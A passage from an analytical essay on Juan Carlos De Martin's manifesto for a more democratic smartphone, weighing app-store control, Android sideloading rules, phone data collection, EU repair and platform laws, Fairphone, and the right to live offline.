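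De Martin replies that for forty years people have installed whatever they liked on personal computers, which counts against the claim that a computer needs a gatekeeper to be usable. The way phones work also supports his reply. The operating system keeps each app apart from the others and requires the user's permission before an app can use the camera or the contacts, wherever the app came from. The store's review is an extra but unreliable layer of protection. In August 2025 the security company Zscaler reported 77 malicious apps on Google Play, with 19 million installations between them.

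But malware did a lot of damage in those forty years. In 2017 attackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it caused damage around the world that the White House estimated at $10 billion. Apple's head of software, Craig Federighi, testified in the Epic case that the amount of malware on Macs was unacceptable. He had an interest in saying so, since he was defending the iPhone's restrictions, but he was also criticising his own company's product. WannaCry, also in 2017, spread between Windows computers through a security flaw without anyone choosing to install it, so attacks like it aren't evidence against open installation.

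Google's figure of 90 is hard to use as evidence for or against open phones, because it compares sources of apps and doesn't measure how many people lose money. A source 90 times worse than a very safe one could still be fairly safe, or it could be very unsafe. De Martin seems right that an open phone is workable, but its owners would have to accept somewhat more fraud, and he gives them little help in judging how much.

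Android was always the more open of the two systems, but Google is now making it less open. Under its new rules, developers must verify their identity with Google and register their apps, even if they never use Google's store. The rules took effect on 30 September 2026 for participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Android developer verification will reach every install source* that they will apply worldwide from January 2027, first to seven distributors, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store, and then to every source of apps over the following months. Students and hobbyists can skip the fee and identity check if they share an app with no more than 50 devices.

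People can still install unregistered apps, but only after several steps, which Simons (2026) lists in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*. They find a setting in the developer menu, turn it on, unlock the phone again and confirm that nobody is pressuring them. Then they restart the phone, wait 24 hours, and return to the menu to allow such apps for a week or indefinitely. The wait is a sensible defence against a common fraud in which a caller says the victim's savings are in danger and talks them through installing an app. Warnings on the screen do little when the caller is explaining them away, but it would be much harder for the caller to keep up the panic for a whole day.

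The 24-hour procedure lets users opt out of the rules, so Keep Android Open, a campaign against them, is wrong to say that they apply to every device "with no opt-out". The campaign also cites F-Droid, a catalogue of free, open-source apps, which calls the rules an "existential threat". That claim is more plausible, because few people will go through all those steps for a small app they have just heard of. Google says that registered apps already account for over 99% of installations, so most users will notice nothing. But the change still greatly affects De Martin's third freedom, because a developer whom Google refuses to register loses the normal route to almost every Android phone outside China. The remaining route depends on a setting that Google can alter with the next update.

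### From websites to apps

App stores would matter less if people did more on the web. Anyone can publish a website without asking Apple or Google, and it opens in any browser. But over the past fifteen years, companies have steered customers towards apps, sometimes by making the website worse. Users benefit because apps often run faster and can work offline. The company gets an icon on the home screen, a customer who stays logged in, and permission to send notifications, the first tool for capturing attention. It also avoids the browser extensions that block advertising and tracking.

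A successful app gives its owner a kind of power that neither Apple nor Google has. TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance created, determines which videos more than a billion people see. Users can delete it, but they then lose their audience and their friends' posts.

TikTok still depended on the stores. In 2024 the United States passed a law that required ByteDance to sell the app's American business and set heavy fines for app stores that kept distributing it. Congress found it easier to act on two stores than on the app's 170 million American users. Apple and Google removed TikTok in January 2025 and restored it about four weeks later, after the government assured them it would not enforce the law. A year later, a mostly American group of investors took over the American business.

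### What the phone reveals about its owner

Several parties collect data from the same phone. An app can read some things without the owner's permission, such as the phone's model, language and time zone, and, on Android, movements that the sensors pick up. With permission, it can also read the owner's exact location, contacts and photos, or use the camera and microphone. The permission window shows what the app would have access to, but gives very little information about who will have the data later.

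In January 2025 hackers published a sample of files from Gravy Analytics, an American company that sold location data. The files named thousands of apps, including Candy Crush and Tinder. Much of the data seems to have come from advertising auctions, in which an app describes the phone to many possible advertisers at once so they can bid to show an ad. Any bidder can keep the description, even one that buys nothing. Some developers said they had never dealt with Gravy, so even the people who made an app may not know that data is being extracted through it.

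In 2018 researchers at Northeastern University tested more than 17,000 Android apps and found none that secretly recorded sound, though some sent recordings of the screen to other companies. The finding about screen recordings supports De Martin's case better than his remark about microphones does.

Switching off satellite location does not necessarily hide where a phone is. Every Wi-Fi router broadcasts an identifier, and Apple and Google have mapped these identifiers using data from passing phones whose position was already known. A phone that detects three or four mapped routers can calculate its own position, often to within a few dozen metres. Shops can use small Bluetooth transmitters to locate phones over shorter distances. Because an app could use the list of nearby identifiers to infer a phone's location without requesting it, iOS and Android now treat the list as location data and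 require permission to read it. Phones also broadcast identifiers, which some shops once used to track customers as they moved around. Recent phones change these identifiers regularly, which has reduced this risk.

Turning off a phone's radios has become harder. Since 2017, the Wi-Fi button on the iPhone's quick menu has only disconnected the phone from its network until the next day, and the owner has to open the main settings to switch Wi-Fi off. In 2021 Android moved its Wi-Fi switch one tap deeper. An Android phone may also keep scanning for routers after its owner turns Wi-Fi off, unless the owner turns off a separate setting. Apple says watches, file sharing and similar features need the radios, which is true, but the companies' location services also work better when more phones keep scanning. A button that only seems to turn Wi-Fi off is a fair example of what De Martin means by an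 unfaithful machine.

The operating system's owner collects data too. Douglas Leith, a computer scientist at Trinity College Dublin, measured in 2021 what phones transmitted with the most private settings he could choose. Even when idle, iPhones and Android phones contacted Apple or Google every four and a half minutes on average, and Android sent Google about twenty times as much data as the iPhone sent Apple. Google disputed his method and said that modern cars report to their makers in a similar way. Network operators also know roughly where every connected phone is, because they have to route calls to it. Italian law makes them keep records of calls and connections for up to six years for investigations of terrorism and other serious crimes, and users cannot opt out of this in their phone's settings.

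Apple has shown how much power the owner of an operating system has over other companies' apps. In April 2021 it began requiring apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Most people refused, and Meta expected to lose about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. No privacy law had hurt the advertising business so much so quickly. In December 2025 the Italian competition authority fined Apple €98 million over the same feature. The authority accepted that Apple could protect its users' privacy, but objected that it had imposed the terms on developers unilaterally and made them ask users for the same consent twice.

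## Twenty proposals for a more democratic smartphone, and what has become law

Apple's tracking prompt gave people a choice that most of them wanted, but Apple alone decided to offer it and has warned that it may withdraw the prompt in Europe. De Martin's manifesto is about phones whose owners would not depend on that kind of goodwill. These phones would be as useful and entertaining as today's but fairer, according to the interview in il Venerdì di Repubblica (2023). The twenty points cover production and repair, hardware and software, app stores, data, and design that encourages addiction. De Martin still teaches them, and the last of the five lectures in his spring 2025 course was called "another smartphone is possible", according to the course programme, Politecnico di Torino's *Lo smartphone*.

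### What "democratic" could mean

The word "democratic" in the book's subtitle can mean that a phone's owner decides what the phone does, that elected bodies make the rules for phones, or that buyers can choose between competing firms. In its most demanding sense, users and workers would help run the companies or the infrastructure. These meanings can conflict. For example, in 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to scan private messages for images of child abuse. A law like that could have a parliament's full backing and still leave owners with less control over their phones.

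De Martin mostly wants owners to control their phones, and elected bodies to secure that control. Saretto reported that De Martin, at his talk in Badia Polesine, hoped for technology with much more respect for "us who buy it". This would be ordinary consumer protection if phones were optional, but De Martin calls it democracy because they are de facto necessary. When people need a phone to bank or deal with the state, its design affects them as citizens, whether or not they are satisfied customers. La Civiltà Cattolica also read the twenty points as a call for institutions to have more control.

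Competition can help owners by letting them switch to a competitor, but it gives them no say in how any competitor behaves. These reforms would do least for collective governance. A repairable, transparent phone with several app stores would still come from a company that answers to its shareholders, and neither its users nor the people who assemble it would have a vote.

### Production and repair

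European law has moved furthest on repair. Since 20 June 2025, manufacturers that sell smartphones in the EU have had to supply spare parts to professional repairers for seven years after they stop selling a model. A battery must keep at least 80% of its capacity after 800 full charges. A label shows how easy the phone is to repair, on a scale from A to E. The ecodesign regulation also requires free operating system updates for five years after a model leaves the market, but its wording covers the updates a manufacturer issues, so a manufacturer could argue that it need not issue any.

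The rule on replaceable batteries requires that owners be able to change the battery themselves with basic tools, but it has a large exception. A manufacturer can reserve the job for professionals if the phone is dustproof and waterproof and its battery keeps 83% of its capacity after 500 charges and 80% after 1,000. Expensive phones can meet those conditions fairly easily. A separate EU regulation will require replaceable batteries in most portable devices from 18 February 2027. It probably won't bring back phones with removable backs, despite many people's expectations, because smartphones have their own rules. The exception reduces owners' independence, but it may not do much harm to the environment, since a longer-lasting battery also saves the energy needed to make a new phone.

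The EU has also adopted a right-to-repair directive, which member states had to apply from 31 July 2026. Manufacturers must repair phones at a reasonable price even after the guarantee runs out, and may not use contracts, hardware or software to obstruct repairs by others unless they have a good reason. The directive's effect will depend largely on what price courts consider reasonable, since an owner will not pay 250 euros to fix a phone worth 200.

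The rules on mines and factories are weaker and take effect later. Companies that sell batteries in the EU were due to start checking their cobalt suppliers for abuses in August 2025, but the EU postponed this to August 2027. A ban on products made with forced labour starts in December 2027. A broader law on human rights in supply chains now covers far fewer companies than the EU first intended, and they have until 2029 to comply. Unlike the measures that help European customers, which arrived roughly on time, those meant to protect Congolese miners have been delayed. Miners in Congo do not vote in European elections, and a demand for "democratic" technology doesn't by itself settle how much their interests should count.

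In October 2024, De Martin told an audience in Badia Polesine that China makes over 90% of phones, America writes the software, and Europe has no influence over any of it. He was too pessimistic about Europe, which makes few phones but is a market no large manufacturer wants to lose. A year earlier, Apple had given the iPhone a USB-C socket worldwide, ahead of an EU deadline for a common charger.

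### Hardware, operating systems and app stores

The most ambitious law on control is the Digital Markets Act, an EU regulation that imposes duties on very large platforms. Apple and Google have had to obey it since March 2024. They must let people install apps and app stores from other sources, uninstall most preinstalled apps and choose a different default browser. They must also let developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. On paper, this restores much of the freedom to install any program, which De Martin says the smartphone took away.

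In practice Apple has kept a good deal of control. It opened the iPhone to other stores only in the EU, and still checks every app before a rival store can offer it. It charged developers who accepted its new terms 50 cents for each first annual installation beyond a million, even for free apps, and in 2025 announced that it would replace this fee with a 5% commission on digital sales. MacPaw, a Ukrainian software company, closed its iPhone app store in February 2026 and blamed Apple's complicated and changing terms. Two of the better-known alternatives, AltStore and the Epic Games Store, are useful mainly to enthusiasts and gamers, and most European iPhone owners have probably never opened either.

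The law has nevertheless weakened Apple's control over which apps people can install on iPhones. In February 2025 AltStore began offering Hot Tub, an app for browsing pornography, which Apple bans from its own store. Apple said it was deeply concerned about children's safety, but it let the app through. The same rule would have made it much harder for Apple to keep Phone Story, the game about the phone industry, off every iPhone, though people who welcome one of these examples may dislike the other.

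In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting what developers could tell their customers about offers outside its store. Apple takes in that much in about half a day, and the maximum fine is 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Apple appealed. It has withheld or delayed some new features in Europe, saying the law would force it to share them with competitors on unsafe terms. Other governments have copied parts of the approach, and Apple had to allow other app stores in Japan in December 2025.

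The act lets a company take security measures only if they are strictly necessary and proportionate. Google's requirement that all Android developers register with it will have to meet that test in Europe. It is hard to see why developers who avoid Google's store should have to register when the operating system could warn users instead. Google can answer that criminals persuade people to ignore warnings. The Commission and the courts will have to decide which consideration matters more.

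Nobody has taken up the freedom to replace the operating system. EU law requires Apple to allow other companies' app stores and browsers, but it doesn't give iPhone owners the right to install another operating system. Samsung, whose phones once allowed this in many countries, removed the option from its newer software in 2025. No law requires replaceable memory or a physical switch for the microphone either. The Librem 5, a niche phone from the American company Purism, does have physical switches, with one for the microphone and cameras, one for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, and one for the mobile network. A software update can't turn a part back on once the owner has switched it off.

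### Data and attention

Europe already has strong data rules but enforces them unevenly. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, requires products to collect only the data they need by default. An older directive requires companies to get consent before reading information from someone's device, unless the service cannot work without it. If authorities enforced these two rules consistently, much of the advertising trade that fed Gravy Analytics would be illegal or impractical in Europe. Hiring more inspectors might achieve more than passing a new law. In 2025 the Commission abandoned a proposed regulation on electronic privacy after eight years of negotiations.

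The Digital Markets Act also requires very large platforms to get consent before combining personal data from their different services. This limits one kind of data extraction but does little about another of De Martin's complaints, that owners cannot see what their phones do, because consenting does not let them check what the phone then sends.

The law has changed most on attention capture since the book came out. The Digital Services Act, a companion to the Digital Markets Act, requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on a profile of the user. It also bans advertising that uses such profiles to target children. In 2024 the Commission made TikTok permanently withdraw from the EU a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos. In February 2026 it provisionally found that TikTok's endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and personalised recommendations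 broke the law because they were addictive. This was the first serious attempt in Europe to treat those features as a violation, whatever the videos contained. TikTok rejected the findings.

The companies that own operating systems could act without waiting for a court. Since 2022, new versions of Android have required apps to ask permission before sending notifications, as iPhones already did. This change to a default setting reached far more people than De Martin's advice to turn notifications off.

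In the title of a December 2025 article on minors, listed by Centro Nexa, De Martin calls for changing social media instead of banning it. A week earlier, Australia had begun enforcing a ban on social media accounts for under-16s. Unlike such a ban, redesign also helps adults, but a government can impose an age limit much faster than it can establish which features of an app are harmful.

### The right to live without one

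Before the twenty points, De Martin demands that people be able to refuse to use digital devices, and this demand has the least support in law. La Civiltà Cattolica lists payments, medical appointments, tickets and bookings among the things people should always be able to arrange without such a device. Italian law gives people a right to use digital tools when dealing with public offices, but no general right to avoid them. Italy has also used European recovery money to open thousands of help points where staff teach people to use online services. These are worthwhile, but they help people adapt to digital devices rather than refuse them.

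Some places outside Italy have gone further. In June 2023, three months before the book appeared, 94% of voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva approved a constitutional right to digital integrity, which includes a right to a life offline. The canton of Neuchâtel followed in 2024. The Brussels region passed a law in January 2024 that requires public offices to remain reachable in person, by telephone and by post, though an office can argue that this would be a disproportionate burden. A Frankfurt court ruled in July 2025 that Germany's national railway could not demand an email address or mobile number from people buying discounted tickets. The court found that this violated data protection law because the railway did not need the information to carry the passenger.

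The most useful change for Italians may come from banking. The Commission's proposal for a new EU payments regulation, published in June 2023, would forbid banks from making customers' identity checks depend on owning a smartphone. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the regulation as a whole in November 2025, but it does not apply yet. A rule like this would bring back the keyring code generator, or something similar, for anyone who wanted it, but it would not reopen closed bank branches.

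This pattern fits De Martin's argument that the state has to protect people early. Forbidding companies to require an app costs little while the alternative still exists, but once the last counter has closed, somebody has to pay for a new one to uphold the same right. The cost is also the best objection to his proposal. If very few people use a counter, everyone else pays for it through taxes or bank charges, and he would need to say how few users should be enough to keep it open.

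### Fairphone as proof

De Martin uses Fairphone, a Dutch company founded in 2013, to show that a different kind of phone is possible. Its current model, released in June 2025 for €599, has a battery and other parts that the owner can replace with a screwdriver, and Fairphone promises software support until 2033. A switch on the side opens a plainer mode with only a few chosen apps. Fairphone also pays factory workers a bonus to bring them closer to a living wage. It says this adds about two euros to the cost of a phone, so richer companies would find it hard to argue that they cannot afford to do the same.

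By early 2022 Fairphone had sold about 400,000 phones, according to the book. De Martin said in Badia Polesine that about 1.5 billion phones are sold each year. At that rate, the whole industry sells 400,000 in under two and a half hours. Fairphone has not grown much since. It sold roughly 100,000 phones in 2024, about one in every 12,000 sold worldwide.

One working phone is enough to show, as De Martin argues, that manufacturers could build phones differently, but these numbers suggest that a better phone won't win customers by itself. Fairphones cost more than rivals with similar cameras and processors, and few people choose a phone for how easily they can repair it in five years. Fairphone is also less independent than its reputation suggests. Most of its customers use Google's Android, its processors come from the American company Qualcomm, and factories in China assemble the phones.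 It sells a version with /e/OS, an Android system without Google's apps, but a small manufacturer cannot offer a third app ecosystem alongside Apple's and Google's.

Larger companies have since adopted one of Fairphone's ideas. In August 2023 Fairphone promised at least eight years of software support for a new model, and within six months Google and Samsung were promising seven years for theirs. Fairphone may deserve some credit, though the EU had already adopted its five-year rule in June 2023. The ecodesign regulation probably covered more new phones in its first month than Fairphone had sold in twelve years.

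### Zagrebelsky's doubt

In his preface, Gustavo Zagrebelsky disagrees with the book about who could bring about such changes. Although he is a former president of the Constitutional Court and spent much of his career on what law can do, he doubts that states can stand up to such large interests, or that they will want to. He places more hope in attractive alternatives and in schools.

Fairphone's sales suggest that his first remedy works slowly, and teaching in schools is not much faster. Italy made digital citizenship part of civic education in 2019, but it is one of three themes in a subject that gets at least 33 hours a year. Understanding how a banking app works also won't remove pupils' need to use it for banking.

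De Martin's short answer in la Repubblica was that people only need to want something different, but he wrote that they first have to understand the position they have reached, generally without being aware of it. He and Zagrebelsky disagree about the state, but both think that knowledge has to come first.

He gave a fuller answer to TPI in December 2025, without mentioning the preface. He argued that the technology companies owe much of their power to being American. An Uzbek, Albanian or Italian company with the same money and skills would not have the same power, and any American president who wanted to could make life hard for the American companies. So he thinks at least one state *can* oppose them. He is nearly as doubtful as Zagrebelsky that European governments will. He attributed their surrender of control partly to incompetence, and said the United States might also have co-opted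 Europe's elites. He also repeated, without giving evidence, the French historian Emmanuel Todd's suggestion that those elites could probably be blackmailed. If he is right about the elites, it is unclear why they would pass the laws he wants.

Yet European governments have passed some of these measures. The Digital Markets Act and the ecodesign rules are hard to explain if those governments are simply captured. De Martin gave the EU only modest credit, saying it had tried to contain Silicon Valley. He noted American complaints of interference and fears within Europe that the Digital Services Act could restrict free expression. Zagrebelsky's doubt now applies better to enforcement than to legislation. President Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies, and in December 2025 the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner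 who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the country. The Commission can fine Apple under existing law, but it needs political backing to do so during a trade dispute.

### From the smartphone to every computer

De Martin has since made his subject much broader, without withdrawing any of his demands. In *The computerization of the world and international cooperation* (2024), he applies his argument to computers of every kind and calls artificial intelligence the current stage of their spread. He writes that a computer turns a passive object that people can generally understand into an active one that is potentially opaque and can be controlled remotely. This extends the idea of the unfaithful machine to televisions, lamps and electricity meters. He returned to the theme in *Sulla computerizzazione del mondo* (2025), an essay for the philosophy journal *aut aut*.

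He now also makes proposals for states and international bodies. He wants every state to develop its own digital capacity, so that none remains a "digital colony", and a binding treaty on weapons that use artificial intelligence. In November 2026 governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, but The Science Diplomat reported that they had not decided whether the rules would be binding. He also suggests giving UN-level institutions the power to pool data, skills and computing resources for problems such as climate change. This is the closest he comes to collective governance, although the members would be governments, not users.

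The demand for national autonomy is in tension with the democratic aim in the book's subtitle. China has gone further than any European country towards controlling its own phones, networks and app stores, and its government uses that control to decide which apps people may have. A European operating system would free Europe from Apple and Google, but its users would still need the manifesto's protections, including against their own governments.
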